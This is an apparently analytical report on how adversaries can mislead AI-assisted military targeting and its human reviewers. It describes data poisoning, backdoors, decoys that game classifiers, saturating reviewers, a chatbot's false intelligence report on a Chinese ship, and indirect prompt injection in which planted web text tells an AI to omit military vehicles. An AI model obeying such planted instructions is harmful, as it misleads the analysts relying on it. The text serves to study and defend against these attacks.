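An adversary can also mislead a system that keeps learning from live data by gradually shifting its baseline for normal activity. Suppose such a system alerts the operator when the number of daily flights from an air base rises more than 30 per cent above the previous week's level. The base usually sends up 20 aircraft a day. A jump to 40 would trigger the alert, but an increase of 10 per cent a week would reach 43 after eight weeks without triggering it. A comparison with figures from two months earlier would reveal the change, but only if someone had kept those figures and thought to check them.

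Poisoned training data is harder to notice from a single recommendation. It can leave a model accurate on nearly everything but wrong about one kind of object, or wrong only when a particular pattern appears in the image, a flaw known as a backdoor. The operator sees a normal label and score, and has reason to trust the model because it has been accurate on other objects. Repeated errors of the same kind may eventually reveal the flaw, but someone has to collect them and compare them across units. Records of where the training data came from can help find the cause.

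An opponent can also corrupt the information a model consults without altering the model. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that decision-support systems are generally more useful when they combine secret intelligence with commercial and public data, but outsiders can influence public data much more easily. The article reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both kinds of source led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. It presents the case as a danger of mixing sources, not as a known deception. A false entry on the operator's map can look like an outdated one, and showing each entry's date and origin would help the operator spot both.

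### China's "counter-AI warfare"

Chinese military writers have combined many of these methods into a single concept, which a May 2025 PLA Daily article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie called counter-AI operations. According to *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025), the article's premise was that opponents such as the United States will rely heavily on AI, so China must learn to disrupt their algorithms as well as build its own.

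According to Defense One, the concept targets data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include junk data, corrupted examples and vehicles whose radar, heat, visual or engine-vibration signature imitates another vehicle's. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and logical tricks to make a model err or waste time on fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power range from missile and cyber strikes on data centres to filling the airwaves with noise that keeps scarce computers busy with useless work. The article in PLA Daily argued that the most reliable approach is to attack all three at once.

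An attacker has reason to combine false targets with attacks on the defender's data. A false signature is easier to detect when the defender can compare several sources, and a broken data link may remove the source that would have exposed it. The operator may not notice the loss, because a map drawn from two sensors can look much like one drawn from five unless the display shows which sensors are missing.

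Articles in a military newspaper are evidence of what officers discuss, but armies do not carry out everything their theorists propose. Defense One reports, however, that a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023, so that pilots had to tell them apart. In *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), Lyle Goldstein of the think tank Defense Priorities judges that the PLA has been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics", and names the war in Ukraine as one reason.

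Defense One describes a Chinese military exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which decoys misled a force using AI-assisted targeting. The commander of Red, the home side, had spread decoy guns across the range, along with imitations of the signatures of troops and units. Blue, which played the enemy, had sensors and AI-assisted targeting that identified these as real targets. Blue fired on them at night and appeared to destroy one artillery battery after another, but the shooting gave away its own positions. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its firing units.

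The order to fire was therefore the most damaging part of the deception. An operator who thinks a false alarm only wastes ammunition will require too little evidence before firing.

The only detailed account of the exercise, in Defense One, omits the date, the number of decoys, what Blue's operators saw, and whether they checked it. Its explanation of the outcome comes from the winning commander. Artillery crews were firing at dummy guns long before AI existed, so Blue might have lost the same way without it. The exercise is good evidence that the PLA rehearses this kind of deception, but much weaker evidence that AI made Blue easier to deceive.

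China would face the same dangers in a war. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found that the PLA wanted decision-support systems and software for merging data. Morris and colleagues note that PLA Daily has complained of officers who rely too much on automated systems. Simpson's essay recommends that Australia prepare much the same methods against its potential enemies. In Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nick Wager of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency accepted that autonomy was in many ways a critical weakness, but saw as much opportunity as vulnerability in it.

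### Decoys in Ukraine and Iran

Deception has become more important in Ukraine because hiding has become so difficult. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) points out that drones and radio intercepts now feed targeting so quickly that detection often leads to an immediate attack. An army that can't hide its vehicles can still try to make the enemy see false ones among them.

Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed drones made of foam or wood alongside its armed Shahed drones. A reflector makes them look enough like Shaheds on radar that defenders treat them as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that about half of the drones in these attacks were decoys. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. Russia could build at least 50 decoys for the price of one $500,000 missile. Ukraine responded with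 interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, so a defender who mistakes a decoy for an armed drone may spend less shooting it down than Russia spent building it.

These decoys work on radar, but whether they work on AI is less clear. Maurin, whose company would benefit if they did, says he is proposing this effect on automated classifiers and has not observed it. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples of a decoy to recognise it. Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports the claim that cheap imitations can draw expensive fire, but it does not yet show how often an operator approved an attack because a model had mislabelled a decoy.

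The best evidence from the 2026 war on Iran concerns what the attackers believed after they had fired. US officials did not know how many of the launchers they had identified and destroyed were real, according to Ynet's account of a 3 April New York Times report on US intelligence assessments of Iran's missile forces. Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* reports that the decoys included dummy missile launchers. By then the Pentagon had claimed to have struck more than 11,000 targets of all kinds in five weeks, according to i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*.

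Later assessments suggested that the damage was less than it had seemed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by early May Iran had regained access to roughly 90 per cent of its underground missile storage and launch sites. The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports that President Trump and his military advisers appear to have overestimated how much damage US forces could do to the sites. The Pentagon's acting press secretary responded by attacking the coverage.

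Decoys explain only part of this. Iran also kept real launchers in caves and bunkers, dug them out after the strikes and used them again, and the published reports don't separate the effect of this from the effect of the decoys. The reports also don't establish whether Maven labelled any decoys as launchers, or whether operators relied on Maven when they approved the strikes. Viral claims about painted aircraft remain unconfirmed.

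Even so, uncertainty on this scale can mislead a commander. Suppose an air force has hit 100 apparent launchers, but 40 were dummies. A commander who believes all 100 were real may move air defences elsewhere or expect the enemy to run out of launchers sooner than it will. If analysts also file pictures of the 40 dummies as confirmed launchers and developers train the next model on them, the decoys will have poisoned the training data without anyone breaking into a computer.

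### How much the machine adds

In *Military Deception*, RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that better sensors and computers favour the side that hides over the side that searches, the opposite of what many strategists had expected for decades. Their argument starts from the advantage deceivers have always had of knowing the truth. An army can measure its own vehicles and radio traffic as often as it likes and use machine learning to produce convincing imitations of them, while the searcher has only noisy and possibly false data to learn from.

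Geist and Blumenthal imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would decide which mixture of decoys, false signals and real equipment would confuse an enemy most. Besides creating false beliefs, these planners might produce scenes that make no sense to software or people, so that the enemy could not tell what was there. The deceiver could also add false traces to genuine radio traffic, which would deprive the enemy of clean examples for training a detector. Some of these ideas have since appeared in Chinese discussion. Chinascope's summary of a January 2026 People's Daily article mentions AI-generated decoys and enemies who waste their fire on them.

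Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that commanders have often hesitated to use deception, because it takes people and equipment away from the fighting and its benefits are hard to predict. If the enemy sees through the deception, it can be worse than useless, because a row of obvious dummies reveals where someone wanted the enemy to look and perhaps what the dummies were supposed to protect. Cheap drones and inflatable vehicles reduce the resources needed, but a decoy that has to pass as real on camera, heat sensor and radar for several days still takes much more work than Maurin's single radio call.

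Deception also worked very well before there was AI to deceive, as the Allies showed in 1944. Before attacking in October 1973, Egypt repeatedly mobilized its forces and stood them down, until Israeli analysts grew used to it. Simpson describes the same slow change in what a learning algorithm treats as normal. Measuring how much the machine adds to the deception would require showing the same decoys to similar operators with and without the machine's labels. Neither the wars nor the Zhurihe exercise offers that comparison.

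The machine can also help the defender by comparing today's image with hundreds of earlier ones and by learning from a deception once someone has recognised it. Analysts can examine the wreckage of a destroyed decoy, and developers can use it as a training example. Maurin therefore expects a false signature to work mainly when the enemy first meets it, and Simpson expects models to be least accurate at the start of a war. Operators are likely to face the most convincing false targets early in a war, when the system's only track record comes from peacetime tests.

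## How can an opponent overload operators or make them distrust the machine?

A convincing decoy takes work, and the operators it targets may learn to recognise it. An opponent can also interfere with operators' decisions without making them believe anything false. It can overload them, so that they have too little time or attention to use the evidence they have, or make them distrust the machine, so that they reject correct advice. Most of the research on these effects also comes from settings without an enemy.

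### The limits of attention

People can miss something in plain view while they are looking for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for small growths in the lungs. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, and 20 of the 24 did not notice it. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. An operator checking whether a truck carries rocket tubes could similarly miss the children beside it.

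Attention also fades quickly. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators on anti-submarine patrols could keep watch before they began missing contacts. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the last. An opponent who can choose when to attack may therefore gain from a long quiet spell beforehand.

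People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they are fresh. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in radiologists, who missed 12 per cent of cancers in a test where half the cases were positive, but 30 per cent when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work.

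Dummies can therefore protect real launchers even from reviewers who have plenty of time. Suppose 50 of 100 vehicles are launchers, and the opponent adds 400 harmless dummies, reducing the launchers' share to a tenth. At the miss rates in the baggage experiment, a reviewer would overlook eight of the 50 launchers instead of three or four. The rates for military imagery may well differ. The same effect hinders anyone checking an accurate model, because if one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the reviewer is searching for a rare item.

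People also make more errors when they hurry. In a pilot study, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read abdominal scans at their normal speed and about twice as fast (*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, 2015). The rate of major misses rose from 10 per cent at normal speed to 26.6 per cent at the faster speed.

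People also rely more on a machine when they are short of time, as Stephen Rice and David Keller (2009) found with a target-search task in *Automation Reliance under Time Pressure*. This can be sensible. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the 95 per cent accurate model was right in 68 per cent of its disagreements with an operator who was 90 per cent accurate. If time pressure cuts the operator's accuracy to 80 per cent, the model will be right in 83 per cent of their roughly 230 disagreements. But if decoys have also cut the model's accuracy to 50 per cent, the operator will be right in 80 per cent of disagreements. Time pressure therefore gives operators a stronger reason to defer to the model in ordinary use, but this habit does the most harm when an opponent's deception has made the model less accurate.

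### Twenty reviewers and a thousand recommendations

An opponent can defeat a review without fooling anyone, by saturating the reviewers with cases. Suppose an air force keeps 20 reviewers on duty round the clock, which takes at least 60 people in eight-hour shifts. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations a day, the 28,800 minutes of daily reviewing time allow 28.8 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the reviewers are busy for about 69 per cent of their shifts and have time for the occasional difficult case.

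The opponent then creates enough false targets to double the number of recommendations. Reviewers now have only 14.4 minutes for each one. If they insist on spending 20 minutes, they can check 1,440 recommendations a day, which leaves 560 unreviewed. After a week the backlog is 3,920 recommendations, or nearly three days' work, and many of the real targets in it will have moved.

The first 440 false targets use up only the reviewers' spare time, so the commander sees busier reviewers but no backlog. Each false target after that leaves another case unreviewed. A headquarters that has coped well with several hundred false targets a day may therefore be close to the point where its review starts to fail.

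An opponent who launches everything at once can also overload a review process that looks adequate when judged by daily averages. The 20 reviewers can check 60 cases an hour. They could handle 300 cases spread over a day without trouble, but if all 300 arrive within one hour, clearing them takes five hours, even if nothing else comes in.

Each of the commander's options for dealing with the 560 cases has a drawback. If reviewers choose which cases to check at random, about half of the 560 in the backlog will be false targets. Approving the backlog without review would lead to about 280 attacks on targets the opponent planted, and dropping it would discard about 280 of the original recommendations. Cutting every check to 14.4 minutes would clear the queue, but reviewers would have to skip steps. They would probably first skip calling another unit or searching older images, because these steps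 take longest, but they are also the most likely to expose a decoy.

An opponent can use decoys to influence which recommendations people review. If reviewers start with the highest-scoring recommendations, good decoys will take up their time because they also score high, while blurred images of real launchers wait. If the commander instead lets the highest-scoring recommendations through automatically and has people check only the doubtful ones, the best decoys will escape review altogether.

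There is little public evidence that saturation has defeated human reviewers in a real war. The closest recent case involves air defence. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* cites a US Army report that describes Iran's attack in the first hours of the 2026 war as the most intense sustained aerial attack on American forces since the Second World War. Defenders intercepted most of it, but on 1 March one drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) adds that the soldiers had left their bunkers and taken off their protective gear after an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier.

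The Army found that radar had not detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded. Neither finding suggests that operators were overloaded, and a crew watching the radar might have had nothing to notice. The case shows the danger of assuming that there is no threat because a warning system is silent, which is an error of omission, but it is not evidence that saturation can overload operators.

### The dispute over Lavender

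Arab News reports that AI helped Israeli analysts go from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants, had marked as many as 37,000 people.

Officers told the magazines that the human check was very short. One said they spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day, mostly after confirming that the person was a man, and felt they added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". The magazines reported that the army had allowed this after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time.

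The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement that The Guardian published the same month, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the military's own additional restrictions. The statement gave no figure for how long each examination takes.

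The statement describes what the rules required, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if practice fell short of the rules. The officers were anonymous, and their experience may not have been typical. The military has records that could settle the question, such as when reviewers opened and approved each file, but it has not published them.

The dispute matters because longer checks require far more labour. One person checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would need about 206 hours, or five weeks' work. At 20 minutes per name, the same task would take more than 12,000 hours, or about six years' work. An army that wants to act on such a list within weeks must employ many more reviewers, examine fewer names or shorten the checks.

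The army's random sample could not replace individual checks if an opponent later changed the data going into the system. Nothing in the published accounts of Lavender suggests that this happened. The pressure they describe came from Israeli commanders' demand for targets.

### The school in Minab

The American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab is the most closely examined case of haste in AI-assisted targeting. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, while Arab News reports at least 168 deaths.

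Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg about a series of missed opportunities. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the database targeting staff used.

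NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images showing no school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture taken seven years before the strike should have shown the new walls. The officials may have used an older or less detailed picture, or may not have recognised what it showed.

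The White House ordered an overwhelming opening attack, which the officials said left less time to finalize targets. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, the Maven software cut much of that work to several minutes.

The Pentagon had also dismantled most of the teams that look for risks to civilians. US Central Command, which ran the strikes, had cut its own team from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the target.

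According to the same officials, some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. If the officials are right, the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the data had been checked.

CNN's sources described a different failure. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to CNN's own report, carried by the Californian television station KEYT.

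In Bloomberg's account, people trusted software to warn them and it did not, while in CNN's they overrode correct warnings. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a database that Maven's users did not see, or if commanders saw them and junior staff did not. Haste would help to explain either failure, since people in a hurry are less likely to look for missing evidence or to stop when a warning appears.

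Much about this strike remains unconfirmed because the Pentagon has still not published its findings and nearly all of the detail comes from anonymous officials. Arab News reports that the United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that people always make the final decision on what to shoot. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, but their finding does not establish how much the software contributed.

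None of these accounts alleges that Iran deceived anyone. The building operated openly as a school, and the false database entry was American and years old. The case is relevant to deliberate attacks because staff who had no time to notice outdated data would probably have missed planted data too. The time pressure in the Minab case came from Washington, but an opponent can also create it, for instance by firing first or by moving launchers so often that any delay means losing them.

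*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes two former US officials who draw different lessons from the war. Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that operators have so little time to review each target that mistakes are inevitable. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, thinks that whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

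Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 echoed Feldstein's concern, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that short decision times turn supervision into "rubber-stamping" and wants the law to require at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack. An operator could cancel an obvious mistake in that time, but could not discover that a map entry is ten years old.

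### When most alarms are false

Operators who have time to think can still go wrong if they stop trusting the machine. Suppose a detector finds 90 of an enemy's 100 real launchers and also gives ten false alarms. Of its 100 alarms, 90 are real, so an operator has good reason to act on one. The enemy then puts out 150 decoys, and the detector flags all of them. Now only 90 of its 250 alarms, or 36 per cent, are real.

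The detector would still score 90 per cent in a test on real launchers. But an operator needs to know how likely a given alarm is to be real, and that depends on how many false targets the enemy has put out.

The enemy gains whether the operators accept or ignore every alarm. If they accept every alarm, they attack 160 things that are not launchers, some of which may be civilian vehicles. Assuming one missile per alarm and no misses, they use about 2.8 missiles for each launcher hit, compared with 1.1 before. The attacks also reveal firing positions. If the operators ignore every alarm, they waste no missiles, but all 100 launchers survive.

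Approving only some of the alarms does not help if the operators have no new evidence for choosing among them. If they approve 36 per cent at random, to match the share that are real, they attack 90 objects and hit about 32 launchers. They still use about 2.8 missiles for each launcher hit, and 68 launchers survive. To do better, they need evidence that distinguishes launchers from decoys, and gathering it takes time. At 20 minutes a check, 250 alarms need 83 hours of work instead of 33, so decoys that make operators distrust the machine also overload them.

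Operators who trust these alarms less because the alarms have become less reliable are showing calibrated reliance, not algorithm aversion. It becomes aversion if they keep doubting the alarms after reliability recovers. If the enemy removes the decoys without the other side noticing, 90 per cent of the alarms will be real again, but operators who have spent a month responding to decoys may go on ignoring the alarms.

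### Crying wolf and visible mistakes

People respond less to alarms after repeated false ones, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton interrupted students during a demanding task with alarms, some of them false. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. If people treated the launcher alarms the same way, they would respond to about 36 per cent of them, which is the middle course that helps little.

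Real workplaces do not always show the effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Christopher Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at five American control centres. Nearly half were false. Controllers at the centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored real conflicts or reacted to them more slowly.

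The controllers had their own radar picture and had often dealt with a conflict before the warning sounded, so they could tell false warnings from real ones without relying on the system's reputation. A targeting operator who sees only a cropped image and a score would find this harder. The controllers also had no enemy making false warnings look real, so their record may overstate how well military operators would cope.

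Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson (2006) concluded in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* that a machine's mistakes damage trust more when the task is easy for the operator. An opponent who wants to spread distrust may therefore prefer to cause absurd errors rather than plausible ones. For example, an operator who sees the machine label a bus "rocket launcher" may trust its next label less, even if that label is correct.

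People can lose trust in a machine even when it outperforms them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though it forecast better than people did.

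Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found a similar effect with a more military task in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*. Students used an automated aid to search photographs of an Army base for a camouflaged soldier. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation raised their trust even when it was unwarranted, so it did not reliably improve their judgment.

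These experiments used civilians, and none shows how soldiers would react to errors an enemy caused. The 44 per cent aversion rate among West Point cadets is too uncertain a measure to show this either.

Some distrust of targeting software has also been justified. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The figures are too old to describe the present system, but they show how much the right level of trust can vary with conditions. An operator who has learned to ignore the software in fog needs to rely on it again in clear weather, and an opponent who provokes obvious errors in good weather makes that harder.

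### The USS Vincennes

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is the best-known case of a crew acting against correct data from a machine. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's AEGIS system tracked the aircraft accurately throughout. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack, but it was climbing.

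The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that describes how busy the Vincennes already was during the seven minutes that the airliner was in the air. The ship was fighting at least two groups of Iranian gunboats at high speed, with one of its guns out of action. Its crew was also watching over a helicopter that had come under fire and tracking an Iranian patrol plane that could have been guiding an attack. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the possible threat.

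The false identification began soon after the airliner took off, when a crew member's console picked up a military identification code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced that the contact was an F-14, but the airliner was not sending that code. Crowe thought the console might have picked up another aircraft, because the operator had set it to listen around Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield the airliner had left. Someone had to change that setting by hand to follow an aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the identification.

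The altitude error came later and is harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, a crew member began to report that it was descending. Three others supported this belief, though it is not clear that they reached it independently. The aircraft was above 13,000 feet when the missiles left the ship.

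The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that the Vincennes' own screens clearly showed the aircraft's course, speed and climb, and that at least one other American ship nearby had read the same data correctly. The newspaper's report *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* said investigators found that the crew had misinterpreted AEGIS data on altitude, speed and bearing.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the case as a bias against automation and write that AEGIS had identified the aircraft as civilian. According to Crowe's review, however, AEGIS could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to make that judgment. The crew set aside a correct AEGIS track that showed the aircraft climbing.

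The crew probably did not distrust the machine, either. Nothing in Crowe's review suggests that anyone saw the correct altitude and decided that AEGIS was wrong. More probably, people who already expected an attack misread the altitude under extreme stress, and their colleagues repeated the mistake. The same crew relied too little on AEGIS's altitude reading and too much on other equipment, whose misleading electronic signal they had accepted without enough checking.

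Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the outcome. The aircraft was still heading for the ship, had come from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings, and it could have attacked even from its true altitude. He concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably with the information he had. Crowe was defending a decision by his own armed forces, but he also proposed that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large display, because the crew had to work out from changing numbers whether an aircraft was climbing or diving.

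## What new openings do language models create?

The crew of the Vincennes could have checked the airliner's altitude by looking at the numbers again. Text from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is harder for an analyst to check because it may draw on dozens of documents.

Armed forces already use language models close to the decision to strike. Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel have used GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*.

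### From a label to a paragraph

A target detector gives an object a label from a fixed list, such as "rocket launcher", and the operator can check that label against the image. A language model can turn a shipping document, an intercepted call and ten web pages into a paragraph about what a ship is carrying. To check that paragraph, the analyst has to trace each sentence to its source and see whether the source supports it. The model writes the paragraph in seconds, but checking it takes an hour if each of the 12 sources takes five minutes.

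The paragraph may also leave out where a claim came from. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing much less of the data's origin.

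Fluent writing seems to discourage checking as well. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results. They relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, a behavior the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The research did not involve intelligence analysts, who are trained to weigh sources but also work under deadlines.

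A language model can also act on what it reads if it is connected to tools such as a search engine, a database or email. Such a system is called an AI agent, and a sentence in a document can change what it does next. Words on a road sign in a drone picture might confuse a detector, but they could not make it search a different road.

### The Chinese ship

The mistaken report that nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship dates from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN revealed it that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

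US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Its answer drew on public information and classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

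Accounts of CNN's report differ on who combined the sources. Ynet writes that the system did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst combined them and gave them to the system. The difference matters because a chatbot that finds its own material can use pages the analyst has never seen.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This step added no evidence. But the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). A commander who opens a report in that format expects someone to have weighed the sources.

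The military prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's text, which cites four sources for the plan. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, learned that a chatbot had helped to produce it, and found the mistake. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts who went back to the underlying information, though Keating notes that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the error was found.

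One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". All of CNN's sources were anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Nobody has alleged that China, Iran or anyone else planted the false information, so on the available evidence this was an error and not an attack.

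### Where an opponent could have caused the same result

An opponent who wanted the Americans to board that ship could have interfered at several points. The opponent could have been a third country, which might have more to gain than China from a clash between China and the United States.

| Step | What an opponent could do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo manifest | Falsify the description of the cargo | Port or customs records from a separate source |
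| Public information | Publish false pages about the ship or its owner | The age and origin of each page, and signs of copying |
| Intercepted messages | Stage a conversation for eavesdroppers | Evidence the speakers did not control, such as photographs of the loading |
| The chatbot's answer | Hide instructions in a document it reads | A search for hidden text, or a second answer that leaves the document out |
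| The standard report | Nothing, because the format already hides doubt | A note of what AI wrote, with links to the evidence |
| Order to board | Create urgency | A rule that someone reads the original evidence first |

Checking the report against the evidence behind it stopped the boarding. This kind of check works when a model has invented something, because the evidence does not support the claim. If an opponent had forged the manifest, the report would have matched its sources and the boarding might have gone ahead. The case is therefore encouraging about human review of AI errors, but it is little guide to how well reviewers would catch a deception.

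Even the successful check came very late. The outcome could have been different if the check had come an hour later or the ship had been an hour closer to port.

### Instructions hidden in the reading matter

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes in the same form. When an analyst asks for a summary of ten reports, the model receives the request and the reports as one long text, with no reliable boundary between the instructions it should follow and the material it should only read. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as influence from outside content whose source has no authority to direct the system.

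The opponent can influence the agent by placing text where it will look, such as on a web page or in an email or database record, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). This doesn't require access to the analyst's computer. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to collect everything published about traffic near the clearing where the truck is parked. One page, an otherwise ordinary local news item, contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to leave out military vehicles. If the model complies, the analyst gets a readable summary with no mention of a launcher and has no particular reason to look for one.

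Some web pages already contain prompt injections, text written to instruct language models, though most of it has nothing to do with war. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Two further sources brought their total to about 15,300 instances. Many came from site owners who wanted to protect their content, identify bots or improve their own reputation. About 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, so an analyst who opened the page to check it would not have seen them.

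The same researchers tested how often models obeyed, in 5,200 trials with 13 models summarizing web pages. The rate reached 8 per cent for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the model also received the page's structure, which shows, for example, that a line comes from a hidden comment. Software that converts documents to plain text before a model reads them may therefore remove a useful warning.

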